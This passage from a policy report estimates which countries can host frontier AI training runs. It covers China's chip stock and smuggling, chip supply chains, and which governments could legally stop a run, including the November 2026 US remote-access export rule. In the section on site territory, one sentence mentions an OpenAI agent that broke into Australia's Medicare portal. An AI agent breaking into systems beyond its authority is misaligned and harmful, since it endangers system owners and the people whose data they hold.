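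Their American share is the lowest of the three, probably in part because they measure capacity in power. A gigawatt of the latest Nvidia chips provides more than twice the compute of a gigawatt of Huawei's, so counting power makes the United States look smaller relative to China than counting compute does. The estimates also cover different years. The gap hardly matters for counting links, since all three methods put roughly two thirds to three quarters of the world's AI capacity in the United States.

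Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at Oxford University have counted the countries where large cloud companies rent out AI chips. This gives a longer list, since a country needs only a modest number of chips for rent to qualify. The list is a better guide to which countries can run a model, or train a small one, than to which can host a frontier run. It also leaves out sites that companies build for their own use, which include most of the largest.

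Countries' shares of AI compute limit how many of them can host a frontier training run. The world has about 20 million H100e, according to an Epoch AI figure used in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, so a site of 170,000 H100e holds a little under 1% of the total. If about 18% of the total lies outside the United States and China, it could fill at most about 21 such sites. Epoch AI has located one site of this size outside those two countries, in Malaysia. Others may exist, but probably not many, because a site this large costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide in a country with an open press. A large undisclosed site in China is a real possibility.

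### China's sites and its total stock of chips

By the strict test, China is not a host at the 2025 frontier, since no located Chinese site reaches 170,000 H100e. The largest is at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, where the operator VNET had four buildings operating in early 2026. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), the site runs on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and its user may be ByteDance, though Epoch AI labels this speculative. VNET has said the campus is for large language models and training. With 123,000 H100e running at 35% of peak, the site could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 135 days. It is hard to defend excluding China because the run would take five extra weeks.

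Huawei's own site at Horinger is the best documented, but its figures still rely heavily on inference. Epoch AI judged that a building had started operating when satellite images showed coloured smears on the cooling fans, a sign that they were spinning, and in one case cars parked out front. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with a combined 81,000 H100e. A fourth was due in December, and a fifth, in early 2028, would bring the total to 141,000. For the fifth building, Epoch AI multiplied a reported capacity of 100,000 accelerator cards by 76%, the reported share of occupied racks in the surrounding district. An unconfirmed report describes a second phase with as many as 50 buildings on the campus.

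Horinger's capacity is now about 5.5% of Colossus 2's, down from 7%, because Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 from 1,112,000 to 1,475,000 H100e in late November. Estimates for Chinese sites can change even more. Epoch AI's June table gave Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, about 130,000 H100e, which would have made it the largest known Chinese site. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), updated a month later, gives 32,000 for the same buildings. The later estimate is probably lower because it assumes the Nvidia H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market with a small fraction of the usual computing speed.

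Only three of the 86 sites in one version of Epoch AI's database were Chinese, which Globaia attributes to the limits of open sources rather than to where China is building. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's figures on computing clusters but treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, and they left China out of their chart of planned expansion for lack of information. Pilz and his co-authors thought Chinese owners may have become more secretive, but did not think this had reduced their own coverage.

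ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimated China's total stock of chips by adding up every source of supply, so its estimate doesn't depend on the missing addresses.

| Source of compute | Best estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
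| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Without the rented capacity, about 1.8 million H100e were inside China. That is roughly 9% of the world total, close to Epoch AI's customs-based share, and more than ten times what the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP requires. A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the compute that Chinese developers would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the ranges are wide enough that it could be luck. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second, so if the speech counted 16-bit operations, this is about 1.6 million H100e.

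Most of these chips are in places outsiders have not identified. By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei has supplied about 700,000 H100e of its two main chips. The Horinger and Ulanqab sites, which both use these chips, together hold about 204,000 H100e. Some of the rest may be in warehouses or have failed, but hundreds of thousands of H100e are probably running somewhere else. One undisclosed site with a third of that running capacity would put China over the bar.

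Chip quality makes this less certain. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese chips may not always deliver their specified speed. If Huawei's chips averaged 25% of peak speed in training instead of 35%, the Ulanqab run would take about 190 days. Older chips and slower networks between buildings could lengthen it further. Chinese developers still do serious training despite these problems, but the problems suggest smaller runs.

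The rented capacity should be counted separately. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's figure for it is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance. Malaysia would be the host state for a run there even if every engineer worked in Beijing. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers probably cannot use such capacity for large-scale training because signals take too long to travel that far. The same reader objected that this delay should not be a barrier. This seems right, because the chips in a training run need fast connections to each other but little contact with the engineers. The reader thought that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle.

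### How many chips reached China illegally

Much of the uncertainty about China's total comes from smuggling. Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to export advanced AI chips to China, and it has tightened the rules several times. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

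The estimate combines two calculations of the same quantity. One starts outside China, with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The cases they describe total almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. The size of the second correction is close to guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of the smuggling had been discovered, with 25% as the central value, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 400,000 at 25% and a million at 10%.

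The other calculation uses evidence from inside China, where reporters have interviewed sellers and seen contracts. It multiplies the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, both of which are very uncertain, then adds a share for buyers who arrange their own supply. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had used this approach earlier, and Epoch AI adopted their range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year per seller.

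For each calculation, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and computes the total, producing a range of estimates. The median was about 530,000 H100e for the calculation from outside China and about 700,000 for the one from inside. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of draws, with more weight on the evidence from indictments. Averaging narrows the combined range, but the result is more precise than either calculation only if their errors are largely independent. They may not be, because some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence and both depend on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find.

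Other estimates are lower but compatible. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, within a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000, and ChinaTalk's cumulative figure for 2024 and 2025 was 452,000 H100e. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newest generation, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single criminal case, so all these figures may change as more cases become public.

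Smuggled chips affect the count of hosts only if enough of them sit in one place. Even 290,000 H100e, the low end of Epoch AI's range, would fill a site above the bar. But much of the reported trade consists of orders for hundreds or a few thousand chips, which suggests many scattered owners. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, though engineers elsewhere may have learned to do so. The chips probably matter more for the total compute Chinese developers can use for many smaller runs and inference than for any single frontier run. Still, because chips are being smuggled, export controls don't prove that China lacks a large site.

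### The number of host states at each threshold

China certainly has enough chips for a training run at the 2025 frontier but has not shown where they are. It should still count as a host at that level, with a note that the evidence is its total stock and the near miss at Ulanqab. For weakest-link risk, wrongly leaving out a host is worse than wrongly including one. An agreement that omitted a real host would leave that country's runs unsupervised, while one that included a country with no frontier site would waste some negotiating effort. China should not count as a host at 870,000 H100e, because a site of that size would hold almost half of the country's compute and need well over a gigawatt of power with Huawei's chips.

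At the low threshold, the five countries with a located site are a minimum, because Epoch AI's database concentrates on the largest sites and was never meant to list small ones. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs less than 0.02% of the world's AI compute, so Britain, France, Germany and Japan very probably qualify, even though researchers describe their role in AI supercomputing as marginal. Firmus has working AI sites in Australia and Singapore that may also be large enough. The threshold that matters is the one at which a badly supervised run becomes dangerous, and nobody knows where that is. If that threshold stays at the frontier, two or three governments have authority over the territory where such runs can take place. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP can be dangerous, or becomes so as developers learn to do more with less compute, there are already too many possible host countries for a negotiation among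 a handful of states to cover.

The table assumes that chips average 35% of peak speed. Indonesia may not belong in the second row, because its site at Batam exceeds the requirement by only about 1%, which is within the margin of error.

| Training run | H100e needed | Host states with a located working site | Number to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days | 3,300 | United States, China, Malaysia, Indonesia, Portugal | at least 5, probably 10 or more |
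| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 200 days | 83,000 | United States, Malaysia, China, Indonesia | 4 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 170,000 | United States, Malaysia | 3, including China |
| 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days (extrapolated to November 2026) | 870,000 | United States | 1 |

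## Counting the countries that supply the chips, capital and talent

The sites in the count run on chips from the same few suppliers, which would take years to replace. Their owners draw money and staff from a somewhat wider group of countries, and these can be replaced sooner. A country that withheld one of these inputs might stop a new host from appearing or an existing one from keeping up with the frontier. For each input, the useful facts are how many countries supply it, how much comes from the largest, and how long a buyer would need to replace it.

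### The stages of making an AI chip

An AI chip is a package of several parts. Logic dies, small pieces of silicon, do the calculations. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, holds the model's data and feeds it quickly to the logic. Different companies usually design the chip, fabricate the logic and make the memory. All the factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light.

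American companies design most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of all AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. AMD has a smaller share, and Huawei is the only large designer outside the United States. Google's share is probably rising. Broadcom, the American company that supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that they equal 2 million Nvidia H100s in computing power, double the previous quarter's total. Developers can switch between designers, but switching among the four American ones would not help a country escape American control, because the US government has authority over all of them.

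TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip and also does the advanced packaging that joins logic to memory. Taiwan held 92% of the world's manufacturing capacity for the most complex logic chips and the United States had none in 2022, before TSMC began production there, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, but at least 80% of TSMC's advanced packaging. A chip designer that needs more wafers can outbid the phone and PC makers that buy many of them, but when packaging ran short in late 2024, the designers had to wait for TSMC to expand.

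Memory is now the scarcest part. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for leading chips, and all three have effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and their lithography machines. Money cannot speed up supply much, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build (CNAS, *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, 2026).

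Lithography has the fewest suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which must expose the same layer several times to draw fine lines. According to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, China imported roughly 90 "immersion" machines, an advanced type of DUV, a year in 2024 and 2025. That was nearly two thirds of ASML's exports of this type.

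The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new think tank that favours stopping these sales, projects that China could match or nearly match the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade if it keeps buying at this rate. If sales stopped today, China would make roughly one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*. Both projections depend on how much Chinese toolmakers progress over ten years, which is hard to forecast. But machines that China has already bought will keep making chips, so the Dutch government has more influence over China's chip output in 2035 than in 2027.

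### How much Huawei can make

Epoch AI forecasts in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) that Huawei will produce AI chips equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e) in 2026, and Nvidia about 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the forecast range. Huawei would make fewer chips, about 1.5 million to Nvidia's 5.9 million, and each would be less powerful, averaging about 0.6 H100e compared with 3.9 for Nvidia's.

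Memory limits Huawei's production more than anything else, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips by adding up the company's sources of memory.

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably Chinese memory of a slower type than HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung HBM from a 2024 stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
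| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI calls the mix uncertain, but the total matches the 1.5 million units that Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. On these figures, about a third of the chips contain foreign memory that Huawei cannot easily buy more of, and Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supplied that year, its output would reach about 11%. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started to produce HBM3, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

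From about 2028, weaker chips become a bigger problem for Huawei than scarce memory. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre with its best mass-production process, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Huawei plans to compensate with larger packages and by linking more chips into one system. Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

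For weakest-link risk, Huawei's total output matters more than how it compares with Nvidia's. At 170,000 H100e per run, Huawei's 2026 output alone would support five simultaneous training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each. Excluding the 950PR, which Huawei designed for inference, leaves about 505,000 H100e, enough for about three runs. These estimates assume that Huawei's chips average 35% of peak speed, which may be generous.

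### Exposure to a supply shock

China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, according to an October 2026 report by Daniel Carey of Epoch AI. Carey used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to trace chips and to model a shock in Taiwan and a US-China decoupling. These tables capture indirect purchases. For example, an American carmaker that buys a Mexican control unit containing a Taiwanese chip depends on Taiwan, though its customs forms list only Mexico. An earlier input-output study, summarised in Brookings' *Hidden Exposure* (2023), found that American manufacturers rely on China far more than standard calculations suggest.

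Bloomberg Economics also expects a war between the United States and China over Taiwan to hurt China more. In its model, reported by Insurance Journal (2026), the war costs the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output. China loses about 11% of its output and the United States 6.6%. These estimates cover whole economies, and AI training is a small part of each. A country could lose most of its chip imports, suffer badly, and still keep one large training site running.

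China is also a supplier state. It has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy come from there, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that such dependencies can take years to undo. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls American self-sufficiency unrealistic but recommends mineral reserves and second suppliers whose materials chipmakers have tested in advance, measures that could greatly reduce China's leverage.

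### Who pays

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would spend roughly $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, while Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would spend about $102 billion. The Chinese total would still pay for three sites as expensive as Stargate Abilene.

The same five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI assigns chip sales to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns it to those companies. The data leave out smuggled chips, which lowers China's share, and do not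 record where the chips are. A chip that Oracle owns in Indonesia counts as Oracle's, so the 71% could overstate how much of the compute is in the United States.

Private investment is even more lopsided. Heffernan gives $285.9 billion for the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion for China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This overstates the gap in total funding, because the Chinese state supplies much of the capital. King's College London puts a new national fund for AI, semiconductors and quantum computing at around $138 billion, and provincial governments run others. But the national fund will be spent over many years, so it is not comparable with one year of American investment. Smaller Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot remain short of cash. They make no profit and have to keep releasing models to attract investors.

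Gulf governments supply some of the capital for American developers through state investment funds. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024, and Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's in September 2025. Both bought minority stakes that other investors could have taken. Anthropic can now also raise money on the stock market, where it listed in November 2026 at a value of more than $1 trillion (Miller, *The chip war's next battleground*). In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment but would probably not derail the AI buildout. For counting host countries, the Gulf states' own data centers matter more than their stakes in American companies.

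### Where researchers train and work

Studies of AI talent usually track researchers who publish at leading conferences and treat the country of their first degree as their country of origin. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, did this for the top fifth of authors at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, in 2019 and 2022. The share with a first degree from China rose from 29% to 47%, while the American share slipped from 20% to 18%. The United States still employed the most, but its share fell from 59% to 42%, and China's rose from 11% to 28%. More recently, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the share of top researchers with a first degree from China at more than half, with more and more of them staying there to work. Conference papers are an imperfect guide because frontier companies publish little about their best models and may employ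 many people who no longer appear in the data.

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The United States still has more of them than any other country, so the drop will take years to change the totals. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per capita.

Researchers move more easily than chip factories. A researcher can leave with a job offer and a visa, taking much of her knowledge with her. A chip factory depends on the machines, gases and technicians around it, so moving one means building another. With remote access, researchers may not need to move. A government trying to withhold talent would have to restrain many individuals, who might already have published what they know. But researchers also need chips. An investor in Shanghai told the Hindustan Times that Chinese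 engineers might change jobs or leave the country if they cannot get enough of them. Control of chips therefore gives a government some influence over where researchers go.

### Why a large share may not stop anyone

Making a leading AI chip requires every stage of production, so the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could each, in principle, block it by refusing to sell. But a refusal works only if every country that can supply that stage joins it. Withholding HBM, for example, requires both South Korea and the United States, and is only as effective as the less strict country's controls. Withholding a part is therefore a weakest-link good among its sellers, even when the danger comes from one buyer.

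Buyers also find substitutes. SMIC was making 7-nanometer-class chips without EUV machines by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier, according to Gregory Allen, an analyst quoted by ICLE (the International Center for Law & Economics). Export controls held SMIC to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, when it had planned hundreds of thousands. Buyers can also avoid the need for a factory by smuggling chips or using them remotely. The United States restricted access to overseas data centers in November 2026, but one consultant expects middlemen to lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

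Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* goes further and calls the controls counterproductive, arguing that they pushed China to finance its own chip industry and to train models more efficiently. The timing only partly supports this. By the article's own account, China's first national chip fund raised $22 billion in 2014, four years before the American restrictions began, so Beijing already wanted independence. Later funds were larger, and the controls may have contributed to that.

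Stockpiles delay the effect of a refusal to sell. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new American controls closed the market, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips. If every foreign sale to China ended today, the roughly 1.8 million H100e already in the country would keep working, enough for runs at the 2025 frontier. But if the largest runs keep growing by a factor of 4.1 a year from the extrapolated 870,000 H100e, one run would need more than 1.8 million within about six months. Cutting off supply can put the frontier out of a country's reach fairly quickly, but it does little against a danger that begins at a fixed run size.

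Suppliers also disagree with one another and sometimes reverse their own decisions. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. IFP writes that Nvidia made about 250,000 of them, then reportedly halted production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. China has since effectively blocked the H200 to favour domestic chips. After a spying scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, Washington tightened its rules again. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), expects a policy somewhere between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly.

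Allied governments have commercial reasons to hold back. In ITIF's economic model, if American chipmakers lost the Chinese market, rivals in South Korea would gain about $21 billion of the business and those in the European Union about $15 billion. Retaliation is another deterrent. After China cut off rare earths and magnets, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia sales had to resume to restart the shipments, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. China's current waivers for rare-earth exports accompany a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, according to bdnews24's *AI bust hurts Chinese stocks far more than GDP* (2026).

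In the table, the replacement times for capital and researchers are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Input | Main supplier countries | Largest share | Time to replace | What weakens a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | United States, China | United States (Nvidia alone has over 60% of compute) | Huawei three to four years behind until at least 2030 | Huawei's own chips |
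| Advanced logic | Taiwan, with some production in the United States | Taiwan, almost every leading chip | Several years | SMIC's older processes |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | South Korea | Several years, with a shortage through 2027 | Stockpiles, smuggling, slower memory |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands | Netherlands, 100% | After 2030 for China | DUV machines already in China |
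| Rare earths for chips | China | China, about 90% | Years | Reserves, second suppliers |
| Private capital | United States, China, Gulf states, others | United States, 23 times China's investment in 2025 | Months | State funds, stock markets |
| Researchers | United States, China, many others | United States | Months for each person | Migration, remote work, publication |

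## Finding which governments can stop a run at a given site

Refusing to sell chips can hold a country back for years, but it does little to stop a run already under way. Which governments can stop that run depends on the site. The cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor is in Malaysia, its operator and chip designer are American, and its customer is Chinese, so all three countries' governments could claim the power to stop a run there. At the site in Inner Mongolia that ByteDance may also use, only the Chinese government could.

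A government can have authority over a run because the site is on its territory, the operator is one of its companies, the chips need its license, or the developer is one of its companies. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) call these grounds "jurisdictional hooks" when they reach activity that would otherwise fall outside a government's authority. They distinguish a legal claim from actual control, which also depends on the government's power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and agreements with other governments.

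### The site's territory

International law lets a state regulate what happens within its borders. In practice this is the strongest basis for stopping a run, because the state also has police and inspectors there. A host government with a suitable law could order the operator to shut down the machines or tell the grid company to disconnect them, perhaps within hours. But developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, and a developer that had sent a copy abroad might resume the run at another site.

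To stop a run, the host government needs a law that covers it and needs to know about it. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This suggests that Malaysia's government did not routinely have those figures, although the country has the largest located site outside the United States. The figures would tell officials how many chips a site has and roughly how hard they are working, but not what they are computing. A host may also be reluctant to act if it fears driving away investors.

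Other governments need the host's help to do anything physical at a site. In June 2025, American agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers together inspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A state can claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that substantially affects its territory. Australia could do so for the OpenAI agent that broke into its Medicare portal, but this would not have let Australian officials turn the agent off.

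### The operator's nationality

A state may also regulate its own companies when they act abroad. This "nationality principle" gives the United States a claim over Oracle's site in Indonesia and its cluster in Johor. Under an earlier proposal that Richardson and colleagues build on, operators would keep records of their customers' computing, check developers' promises about that computing and enforce government rules. An operator that runs the machines itself could close a customer's account from its headquarters within minutes, so most of the delay would come from the government's decision.

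The laws that the review cites, the American CLOUD Act and several Chinese laws, can compel companies to give their government access to data stored abroad, but they do not let it stop a run. For that, a government would probably need a new law or order, and Richardson and colleagues expect it would have to negotiate with the host state. President Trump has spoken of restricting data centers that American companies operate abroad, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear how his comments may become policy.

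Stopping a run through the operator's home government fails when that government will not act, or when the host country forbids the operator to obey a foreign order. This approach is also weak when the operator supplies only the building and each customer runs its own machines.

Richardson and colleagues measured how often foreign data centers have an American operator. They searched 193 countries and found 775 projects, including planned ones, in 123 of them, worth about $360 billion in total. For each country, they asked the search tool Perplexity whether it had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies to build them. When the tool gave no clear answer, they searched Google and industry databases. They checked every entry by hand and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

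The team counted a company as the operator if it ran the data center or provided its cloud service, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few owners publish how many chips a site has, so the team used investment as a rough proxy for computing power.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
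| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate few of the projects but many of the expensive ones. They account for about 75% of the investment with an identified operator. Their share of all the investment in the sample could be anywhere from 48% to 84%, depending on who runs the rest. Chinese companies operating outside China account for about 1%. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa each have more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

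To estimate the share of the world's computing capacity within reach of American law, Richardson and colleagues added sites in the United States to foreign sites with American operators:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The 54% is a market research firm's estimate of the American share of hyperscale data center capacity. Hyperscale data centers are the very large sites that cloud companies use for all kinds of computing. For AI data centers, the team replaced 48% with 56% and got 80%. Epoch AI's customs-based figures for AI chips give a similar result. If 72% of AI compute is in the United States, 10% is in China with no American operators, and American companies operate 56% of the remaining 18%, the total is about 82%.

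The sample could undercount or overcount American-run sites. A search for "sovereign" projects may miss ordinary commercial sites, many of which American cloud companies run, but large partnerships with those companies are easy to find because the press covers them. Chinese projects are probably underrepresented, and some planned projects will never open: the team found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious problems for 12% of projects overall and 30% in Malaysia. The team also counted Equinix, which mainly rents out space in its buildings, as the same kind of operator as Amazon, which runs the machines. Most of the projects are far too small for a frontier run, so the review is better evidence about the reach of American law than about the handful of sites where such a run could happen.

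### The license on the chips

Export law can give a government a claim over goods after they leave the country. The American licensing rules for advanced AI chips also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify. Export law therefore reaches more foreign sites than jurisdiction based on the operator's nationality, though not sites that use Huawei's chips.

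A license requirement works best before delivery, when a refusal leaves the site without its chips. It has much less force afterwards, and officials cannot switch installed chips off themselves. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, confirmed that its license requirement applies to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. But Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS did not require genuine data center operators to stop using chips they had already installed.

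Enforcement can also take much longer than a training run. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion that it had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and American prosecutors were still criminally investigating it in November 2026. Several 100-day runs could have finished one after another in that period.

Until November 2026 it was also unclear whether a Chinese company needed a license from any government to rent chips abroad. A 2023 rule had barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power to such a company. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips rented them from data centers in Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among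 the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review (2026). Some of the imported chips probably went on to China illegally, but renting them appeared to be legal.

### The American rule on remote access

BIS released an interim final rule on November 16, 2026 to close this gap. This type of rule binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. It took effect on November 19, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

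Under the main provision, a supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or one of about 20 other places under an American arms embargo. The rule does not cover chips in American data centers, because those chips have not been exported, so it does not apply when a Chinese company rents computing power in Texas.

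BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. BIS counts multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total as two operations. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Multiplying by the number of bits makes different formats comparable, since a chip that works on 16-bit numbers at half the speed has the same TPP. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s:

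12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is very little computing power for frontier training. At 35% of peak speed, 758 H100s would take more than 14 months to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about 60 years to complete one of 5 × 10²⁶. The rule counts all the computing power a data center provides to these companies and adds together linked data centers that share their workloads, so an operator cannot avoid a license by splitting a customer's chips between two linked buildings.

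The supplier must find out who the data center's customers are and how the data center checks them, including whether a company from one of the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. If the data center cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The supplier must also look beyond direct customers, because a license is necessary even if a company from another country rents the chips and uses them to train models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

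The rule can also apply to chips already installed at a foreign site, as a second article in the National Law Review (2026) notes. If a data center starts providing computing power above the threshold to one of these companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its authorization, even if the present owner played no part in the original import. Sites that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Morrison Foerster says that sites that miss the deadline may face "future export restrictions". Those could block a site's next delivery of chips, but a 100-day training run that began on November 19 would be almost finished by the deadline.

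Data centers that provide computing power only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Their chips can usually train other models too. Using them that way would end the exemption, but officials might not notice.

A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk there that chips will go to prohibited buyers. The United Arab Emirates has its own license requirement. When reviewing license applications for the five countries, officials will consider how well the government enforces export controls and cooperates with BIS. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent need no license under the five-country provision if the supplier files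 monthly reports. Oracle could therefore import chips into Johor without a country license. It would still need a license to provide ByteDance with computing power above the threshold, because the remote-access provision has no exception for American operators, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

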